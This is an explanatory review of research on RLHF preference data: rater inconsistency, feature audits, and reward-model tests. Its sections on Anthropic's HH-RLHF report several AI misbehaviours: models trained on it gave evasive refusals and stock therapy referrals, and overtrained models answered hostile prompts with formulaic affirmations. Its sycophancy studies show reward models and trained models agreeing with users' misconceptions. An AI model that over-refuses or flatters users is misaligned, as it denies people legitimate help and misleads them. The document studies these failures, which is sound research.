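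The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later psychologists showed that people also construct preferences while answering, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as a 90% survival rate than as a 10% mortality rate.

Constructed preferences matter most for neutral replies. The reply about Kanye West offered no strong opinion and said that judging someone's character requires looking carefully at what they have said and done. A rater could reasonably see that as balanced or as evasive. Another reply suggested dropping a conversation about slavery and racism, and the same rater gave it scores of 90 and 59. When a neutral reply wins a comparison, the result may depend partly on which interpretation the rater thought of first.

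The classification is much less certain than the scores. The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They judged that nobody could hold one about greetings and thanks, so it's no surprise that all 18 cases with generic content were classed as non-attitudes. A rater who had changed how they used the scale could have produced the same numbers. The greeting also carries extra weight because its three scores make three pairs.

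Repeated ratings can't show whether different raters interpret an item the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first would consistently choose the matter-of-fact reply to the frightened traveller and the second the warm one, so both would pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters, or testing statistically whether groups interpret the same item differently.

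### Which inconsistencies affect the score

Some inconsistency cancels out when developers combine many ratings. PluriHarms contained two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, one from a security researcher's viewpoint and the other from a penetration-testing student's. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the two prompts' average scores were 48 and 49.

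Two prompts about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. The wording moved raters' scores in a shared direction, so averaging across raters would not remove the 15-point gap. One researcher judged the prompts equivalent, and the gap is an error only if that judgment was right. Someone could reasonably consider a request to ignore alarms worse than a request to maximise power output.

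Choices between replies follow the same pattern. Raters who choose at random because they have no opinion shrink a reply's lead but leave it ahead, as do raters who press the wrong button. But if raters without an opinion tend to pick the safer-looking reply, that reply can move ahead of one preferred by the raters who do have an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that less consistent raters' scores lean in one direction. They report that filtering out these raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. A prompt's verdict was "harmful" if most raters scored it above 50. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

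This result uses a different measure of consistency from the repeated ratings. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in the same rater's scores on random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who scores them all 95 would count as consistent, while one who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones might not. The higher harm scores could come partly from raters who react more to the topic than to the details of the request.

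The flips also came from simulated panels of five raters, and where raters were closely split on a prompt, almost any change of panel could reverse the majority. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the majority on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

Inattention could also explain all of these findings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items reliably, and that it varies with wording and type of content. The second point is weaker than the first, because raters may pay least attention to dull content such as greetings, which would also make inconsistency vary with content. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so it is difficult to screen out unreliable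 raters in advance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that better statistical models could solve the problem, for instance by giving each rater their own noise level. They are concerned that a noise model treats someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts like someone who has no preference or whose choice depends on the order of the replies. They accept that training on the first person's weak preference can be defensible. Even with more parameters, developers wouldn't know whether to keep a rating, discard it or rewrite the question.

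They did not test whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent ratings would produce a better reward model. They also concede that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering the survey questions behind much of the theory, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Few preference datasets can show how common the problem is, because raters rarely see the same item twice. Repeating some items would be cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

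### Errors that an overall score underweights

A rater can be perfectly consistent and still overlook important errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on language models of that period, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error, while a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Together they supplied 4,440 annotations of 900 outputs.

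The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, too few to estimate their effects reliably.

Factual errors may have had a low weight because raters missed them, not because raters didn't care about facts. Crowdworkers agreed closely about refusals, which are easy to spot (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less about factual errors, which take effort to check (0.64). They also let their general impression of an output influence their checklist ratings. When the researchers showed them an output written for a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as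 less factual and more self-contradictory, even though an answer to the wrong question can be accurate and consistent.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The researchers checked a sample of outputs for errors themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They also judged cautious replies to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies, partly because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

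The cautious replies also received the lowest overall scores of any group, and across all outputs assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68. This is evidence against raters generally favoring caution, but the instruction to be cautious changed more than the tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and one model given the instruction said it didn't know about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The experiment didn't test replies that are neutral or emotionally distant but still answer the question confidently.

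Hosking and colleagues suggested that trained and well-motivated raters might make fewer of these mistakes. Their crowdworkers set their own criteria for the overall score, whereas commercial raters often follow detailed guidelines and can look things up. The effects found in 2023 may therefore differ in size in newer datasets, but the same method can be used to measure them, since it requires only a separate check of the facts.

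### Scoring replies separately or comparing them

The form of the question can also change which reply wins. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Some workers saw one reply at a time and rated it from 1 to 7. Others saw both replies and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers counted the reply with the higher rating as the winner and checked whether the direct comparison gave the same result.

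The two methods agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. They would have agreed on about 33% by chance, given how often each produced a tie or a win for either reply. Most of the disagreement involved ties. In about 45% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other produced a tie, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

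Different people did the ratings and the comparisons, so the format explains only part of the disagreement. Even among workers making direct comparisons, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. Disagreements between ratings and comparisons were also concentrated among replies with similar ratings. In one case, the workers comparing two replies favoured the dense one and found the other dull, while those rating replies one at a time marked the dense reply down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

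The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected how well a trained system appeared to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. Human judges assessed the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared replies directly, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they rated replies separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer who used only one of these tests could not tell that the advantage depended on the test.

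### The reasons raters give

Asking raters to explain their choices seems like the most direct way to learn what they value. NVIDIA did this for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote 10 to 50 words to justify their preference. The researchers then searched these explanations for common words associated with particular qualities, such as "accurate" for correctness or "concise" for length.

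Of the explanations, 49.4% mentioned correctness and 49.5% mentioned coherence, a category that includes clarity, relevance and formatting. Length or detail came up in 31.2%, general helpfulness in 16.5% and complexity in 9.2%. For science and mathematics prompts, 62.4% mentioned correctness.

The search had no category for warmth, sympathy, neutrality or tone, so it can't show how often raters mentioned them. It also missed any explanation that used less common words. The percentages also depend on how much people wrote. In the previous version of the dataset, explanations were more than twice as long and 67.7% mentioned correctness.

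The instructions also shaped the explanations. Raters had to judge overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and could use length or complexity to decide only when everything else was equal. If two replies seemed tied, they had to slightly favour the shorter one. They also had to prefer a reply that acknowledged uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, and to mark unwarranted refusals as a fault. A preference for hedging on ambiguous questions could therefore reflect NVIDIA's policy rather than the raters' taste. Wang and colleagues attribute the frequent mentions of length in explanations about code partly to an instruction to check whether the code had enough comments.

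Raters may also be unaware of what influenced them, or may give the reason they think a careful rater should give. Someone who trusted a reply because it sounded confident would probably write that it was more accurate. Hosking and colleagues similarly argue that asking raters to justify their scores, as an earlier study did, is unlikely to reveal all of their biases.

HelpSteer3 is especially poorly suited to studying the effects of warmth. Raters were instructed to skip requests for advice in high-risk areas, such as when a person feels depressed or suicidal and asks what to do. The researchers also kept only the three judgments on each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This filtering helps explain the dataset's high agreement score of 0.89, and would tend to remove pairs on which people had strong but opposite feelings about tone.

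### Whether strain changes what raters reward

Raters may also choose differently when they are distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people working under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. The hypothesis is untested, as the paper presents no data from preference raters, and most of its evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material.

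If the hypothesis is right, the effect would favor warm replies over distant ones. The frightened traveller would get more reassurance, and the fact about engines might come later.

The paper uses invented numbers to show how a small effect could survive. In its example, raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points. A reply that would otherwise win half of its comparisons then wins 53%, which gives it a fitted lead of 0.12. If the policy starts by writing two such replies equally often and trains with the penalty weight β set to 0.25, it ends up writing the validating one 62% of the time.

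Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also make similar judgments, so a large workforce can provide much less information than the same number of independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data would be about as informative as choices from 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't itself shift the average.

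Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions:

- A rater's preference for unconditional validation should grow with cumulative exposure to distressing content.
- In affected models, the validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral factual questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
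- When a user is distressed, affected models should offer more validation relative to advice and referrals.
- On prompts at the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean toward support.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. The other four are about how finished models behave, which has many possible causes. A company may have deliberately made its chatbot comforting, or a system prompt may have changed its tone. More validation in responses to prompts about loneliness would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit a sensible design decision to treat lonely users differently.

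The planned pilot study would compare three training stages of the open model Tülu 3 on 200 prompts to test whether the proposed measures of validation are reliable and distinguish emotional prompts from neutral ones. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so the pilot can't show how strain affects human raters.

Examining the order in which raters make their choices could provide better evidence. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable through a session, or if any drift disappeared after accounting for changes in prompt topics, model versions and instructions. Repeating the same comparisons early and late in a session would make drift easier to detect, though ordinary tiredness could also cause it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest isolating the effect of strain with a controlled experiment that compares choices under neutral and stressful conditions. They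 call for ethical review because the experiment could retraumatise some participants.

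## Which features of a reply predict raters' choices

Researchers can audit a preference dataset by checking which kinds of reply raters tend to choose, even if the dataset has no repeated ratings or written reasons. If raters usually choose replies with bulleted lists over equally long replies without them across thousands of comparisons, a reward model trained on those choices will probably score replies with lists higher, whatever the raters' reasons were.

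### How an audit works

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted features from the data rather than starting, as many audits do, with a list of features they expected to matter, such as length or politeness. This approach can find features that researchers didn't think to look for. They studied seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so their results describe choices where raters' tastes could matter.

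The researchers used an embedding model to turn each reply into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted reply B's numbers from reply A's. People can't interpret these differences directly, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features out of a larger set. Each dataset had its own 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair. A feature has a positive value when reply A shows more of it and a negative value when reply B does.

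Next, the researchers gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strong, and it described the difference between the replies in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second language model judged which reply the phrase fitted better in each of 300 new pairs. The researchers kept a feature only if these judgments correlated with the feature's values, since otherwise the phrase didn't describe what the network had detected.

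Only then did they bring in the raters' choices, using a separate regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data. The term with ℓ holds length fixed, so the effect measured for lists isn't due to replies with lists tending to be longer. The researchers then converted each effect into a change in win rate, which is the probability that reply A wins when it has more of the feature minus the probability that it wins when reply B has more. Because they had shuffled the order of the replies, a change of +10 percentage points means that the reply with the feature wins about 55% of the time against an equally long reply without it.

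To see how much of the raters' behavior the features capture, the researchers predicted choices from all of a dataset's features together and scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). Suppose we randomly draw one comparison in which the rater chose reply A and one in which the rater chose reply B. AUC is the probability that the prediction for A is higher in the first comparison than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

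Across five datasets, the features predicted raters' choices with a mean AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for reward models fine-tuned on the same data. The gap was small on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models (0.700 against 0.716). It was much larger on Anthropic's HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789), so the features leave out most of what the reward model learned from those raters.

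The features also partly match the reasons raters give. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries, some raters explained their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair of replies being compared, versus 33% when features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

In a simpler kind of audit, a language model guesses the rater's reason. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, did this for 18,319 Arena votes. After they merged similar reasons, 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences the model named. The model cited clarity in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. The mix changed with the topic, and humor and engagement hardly mattered for questions about computer science.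 Fifty people who saw the same comparisons picked the model's suggested reason more than 70% of the time, but they too were guessing why someone else had voted that way and may have chosen a plausible reason rather than the real one. None of the seven most common categories concerns refusals, which had the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes.

### What raters had the chance to choose

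Movva and colleagues first examined how the replies in each dataset differed, before looking at which ones raters chose. They call these differences measurable preferences. If both replies to the frightened traveller are warm, we can't learn anything about warmth from the rater's choice. Expressed preferences are the features that predict which reply raters chose. A feature must be measurable to be expressed, but some measurable features aren't expressed because raters don't seem to care about them.

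PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that predict raters' choices depend on the replies being compared. Both projects gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. In PRISM, the replies came from 21 models, sampled independently with a setting that encourages variety. They differed in style, tone, and whether the model answered at all. In Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to express diverse values in four replies to each prompt. Those replies were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, for example by recommending luxury or budget options.

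Community Alignment contains little evidence about how refusals affect raters' choices, because its replies seldom differed in whether they refused. A developer who trained on it and saw no effect of refusing could conclude that raters don't care about refusals, when the replies varied too little to tell. Developers can check for this lack of variation before they pay for any ratings, since the first two steps of the method need only the replies.

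### Neutral, cautious and distant replies

The table lists the features closest to neutrality, caution and emotional distance in the five datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed in most detail. The figures are percentage-point changes in win rate, with length held fixed.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
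| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
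| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Impersonal, analytical descriptions | −9 |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |

PRISM raters liked neutral wording, but they also wanted a substantive answer. Their strongest preference, at +44 points, was for an informative reply of several sentences over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment. They also favored replies that gave substantive information about abortion (+11) and neutral discussions of religion (+9). A reply that set out the main positions on a disputed question would tend to beat one that only disclaimed having an opinion. The figures may exaggerate everyday differences in taste, because the researchers compared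 only each rater's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked reply.

Cautious replies that gave no answer did badly in almost every dataset where this could be tested. This fits the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which replies written to sound cautious and defensive received the lowest overall scores. Arena voters gave the largest penalty, 21 points, to a feature that covers disclaimers, hypotheticals and attributing views to third parties. Community Alignment raters hardly reacted (+1) to a milder form of caution, making an answer depend on the user's circumstances.

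The evidence on emotional distance is weaker and mixed. Community Alignment raters penalised impersonal descriptions, but they also penalised a focus on feelings. In HH-RLHF, good wishes and affirmations made no difference to a reply's chances of being chosen. Two PRISM features have nearly the same description but opposite effects: an impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions (+5) and a neutral, informational tone that avoids personal opinions (−8). The second feature may partly reflect replies that avoided the question, and a short phrase can't fully describe what a feature responds to. Some of the small effects are also unreliable, as 10 of the 23 PRISM features and 9 of the 24 in HH-RLHF had no statistically significant effect on choices.

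Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. This helps show whether an average conceals two opposed groups, such as raters who want feelings acknowledged and raters who don't. A focus on emotions and empathy was among the features that divided raters least. For about two-thirds of them, a one-standard-deviation increase in that focus would change the odds of choosing a reply by no more than about 10%. Raters disagreed far more about layout. Replies in paragraphs instead of lists lost 48 points on average, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred them.

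This doesn't show what the frightened traveller would want. The features describe only the replies, because adding the prompts did not consistently improve predictions, and each effect is averaged over all prompts. A warm opening could greatly help anxious people and annoy everyone else, yet have an average effect close to zero.

All of these effects are correlations. Each regression controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Sustainability is the clearest case. Community Alignment replies that stressed environmental friendliness lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. The researchers read the comparisons and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting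 clothes to reduce waste. Raters probably objected to the irrelevance, but a reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any reply that mentions the environment, even when the user asked about it.

The apparent effect of caution could also be confounded. If models hedge mainly when they lack information, raters who seem to penalise hedging may be reacting to what the reply leaves out. Showing that the wording itself matters would require counterfactual pairs, in which only the wording changes. A reward model can learn the correlation between hedging and lower ratings in either case.

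### Why the datasets disagree

Movva and colleagues also had a language model look for the same 12 general features in 10,000 comparisons from each dataset. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. Replies that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences did better on Reddit but worse in Community Alignment.

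The raters in these projects were doing different things. On Reddit, they are readers who upvote other people's comments, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. A joke can entertain thousands of readers without helping the person who asked. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to raise contentious subjects, where jokes and slang can easily seem disrespectful and a neutral tone is an obvious merit. Arena voters submit their own requests and compare two models' responses, so a refusal leaves them without what they asked for.

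Voters' choices also depend on what they wanted from the model. The researchers read the Arena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had usually declined a toxic request correctly, while the other had written the requested content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the reply with the content. Replies that avoided sexual descriptions lost 14 points, even after the researchers removed every comparison containing an explicit refusal. The 31-point penalty for refusals therefore reflects both that voters disliked being refused and that they liked what the other model wrote.

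Raters' choices could also reflect a dislike of how models refuse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that their audit of rater strain separate formulaic refusals, which repeat stock safety language, from supportive ones, which acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest where to find help. An audit that doesn't separate them can't show whether raters would accept a supportive refusal.

Instructions can produce opposite preferences even within one dataset. HH-RLHF raters penalised deflection and going along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points each. The dataset mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm. If refusals tend to lose when raters judge helpfulness and win when they judge harm, pooling the two kinds of judgment may hide both effects. That could explain why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an audit of the same dataset, found that refusing barely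 separated chosen replies from rejected ones. The chosen replies were slightly longer and slightly more positive in emotional tone, but length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence alone.

Developers often mix several datasets to train one reward model, which may average out conflicting preferences. The change of −31 points above means that refusals won about 35% of the Arena comparisons in which they appeared, while in HH-RLHF the reply that refused a violent or illegal request won about 57%. In an equal mixture of the two kinds of comparison, refusals would win about 46%. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the prompts would score a refusal 0.17 points below the alternative. This small penalty would match neither group of raters, since the Arena raters disliked refusals more strongly and the HH-RLHF raters slightly favored them.

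A real reward model reads the prompt, so it might learn to favor refusing a request for help with burglary and to favor answering a request for erotic fiction. Conflicting preferences cause more trouble when the prompts look alike. A question about religion could come from a PRISM participant who wanted a measured answer or from an Arena voter who would enjoy a joke, and the text may not show which. The pooled score then depends on how many comparisons each dataset contributed, which developers may have decided for other reasons.

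### How Anthropic's data came to reward evasion

The best-documented case of raters' choices producing an evasive chatbot comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and Anthropic treated the other reply as the better one for training (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

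Researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers for their writing ability rather than their judgment, and later found that researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

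The harmlessness task favoured evasive replies. A worker who has to pick the more harmful of two replies will almost never pick "I can't answer that", so the flat refusal ends up on the preferred side. To produce one, the model needs only to recognise a sensitive request, which is much easier than learning to be helpful. Each conversation also continued from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained many replies the model shouldn't give and hardly any good responses to someone with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan, but their raters seldom had the chance to choose such a reply.

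Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

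Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. Anthropic kept about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced the human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 from a language model. The model based each label on one of 16 written principles, such as preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained why it objected to a request.

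When testing the finished models, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the thoughtful reply over the evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness ratings of the model trained on human labels declined late in its training. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which raters would not have penalised under the old question. Anthropic had also changed its supplier of crowdworkers, so the comparison with earlier results isn't clean. Still, the original preference for evasion seems to have come in large part from a narrow question. Raters asked only about harm had no reason to mark down a useless reply, and in HH-RLHF as a whole, raters penalised deflection.

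Replacing the human labels didn't make it safe to optimize heavily for the score. When Anthropic trained the new assistant for too long, it could become overly harsh, or it would answer most hostile prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for." It gave one such reply to a question about whether white people are superior. Earlier models had given stock refusals instead.

### Agreement with the user

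The helpfulness half of HH-RLHF also became the main evidence that raters reward sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from it and had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features chosen in advance, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then fitted one regression to all the features together:

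P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of that feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight. Fitting the features jointly separates their effects better than testing them one by one, but it can't account for features that nobody listed.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. This suggests that a readable list of features can describe HH-RLHF choices fairly well, at least in the helpfulness half, although the 32 features from the sparse autoencoder did not describe them well.

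Even the most influential features, taken alone, raised a reply's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56%. But the effects combine, so a reply with four such advantages would be chosen about 72% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped, so replies that were true and agreed with the user did best. Truthfulness and agreement conflict only when the user is wrong.

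Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared corrections with replies that agreed persuasively. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

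The tests were hard, partly because the researchers used another reward model to select each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually convincing. The bare corrections lost partly because they explained nothing. The human raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They couldn't look anything up, and were probably persuaded by a well-written reply that they didn't recognise as false.

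Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, made the chosen replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model repeated users' mistakes more often and more often praised work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

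A newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate agreement with the user. It sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In an earlier check on 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgment of three researchers 92% of the time.

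Raters modestly preferred the more agreeable reply. In HH-RLHF, they chose it in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the replies differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

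Much of the preference for agreeable replies appeared where agreement was appropriate and few people would call it sycophancy. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. The results diverged when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

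Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of these differences to the rater's role. An Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim, while an HH-RLHF crowdworker was playing a user and a Community Alignment annotator was taking part in a study of values. The datasets also contain different kinds of claims, so the role can't explain all of the differences. The results are evidence against the broad claim that raters simply like being agreed with. But the paper points out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters can reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model can still learn to score agreement highly.

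### Changing the labels

If an audit finds a pattern that developers don't want, they can edit the choices responsible for it and train again. Movva and colleagues tried this with the Arena votes against refusals. They swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 of the comparisons where the feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the edited data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a collection of problems in which a reward model must score the correct reply highest.

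With the original votes, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety problems right, far below the 25% expected from random scores. It had learned to prefer unsafe replies. After 1,000 swaps, its accuracy on the safety problems was 46.2%. Changes on the other parts of the test, including math and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

Unlike the regressions, this was an experiment, and it shows that a small number of votes caused much of the reward model's preference for unsafe replies. Those votes weren't necessarily mistakes, since many of the voters had asked for a story and chosen the reply that contained one. Swapping the labels replaced their preferences in the data with a policy about what a chatbot should write.

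The same edit changed the chatbot ranking that the researchers calculated from Arena votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of the original differences between models therefore reflected how often each refused.

Other researchers look for suspect labels without naming a feature first. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an existing reward model to check five open preference datasets, some of them labelled by GPT-4 instead of people. In four of the five, it scored the chosen reply higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth contained only code, where a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to notice. They combined these scores with ratings of prompt quality to select a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key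 benchmarks. But when a label and a reward model disagree, either could be wrong. Filtering this way can remove careless choices, but also sincere ones by people whose tastes differ from those of the raters whose choices trained the reward model.

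## What changes the score when one feature is altered

Researchers can score any text with a reward model as often as they like, so they can test a feature such as hedging on its own. They can add a hedge to a reply, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. Audits of preference data can't separate the feature from others that tend to appear with it.

### Building pairs that differ in one feature

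The simplest test compares the average scores of replies with and without a feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can mislead. Suppose the negative film reviews in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones. Positive reviews will then score higher on average even if the reward model ignores sentiment and only penalises typos. Collecting more reviews with the same imbalance in typos won't fix this.

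What researchers want instead is the average of

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

where y₁ and y₀ are two versions of one reply to prompt x, identical except that only y₁ has the feature. Such counterfactual pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite a reply, changing one thing and nothing else. Language models follow the first half of that instruction better than the second. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos while it changes something else.

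Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting each reply twice. To check the method, they picked a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. The table shows what happens to one of these reviews.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
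| Rewritten once | "Great to see some of" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | "It was great to see some of" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

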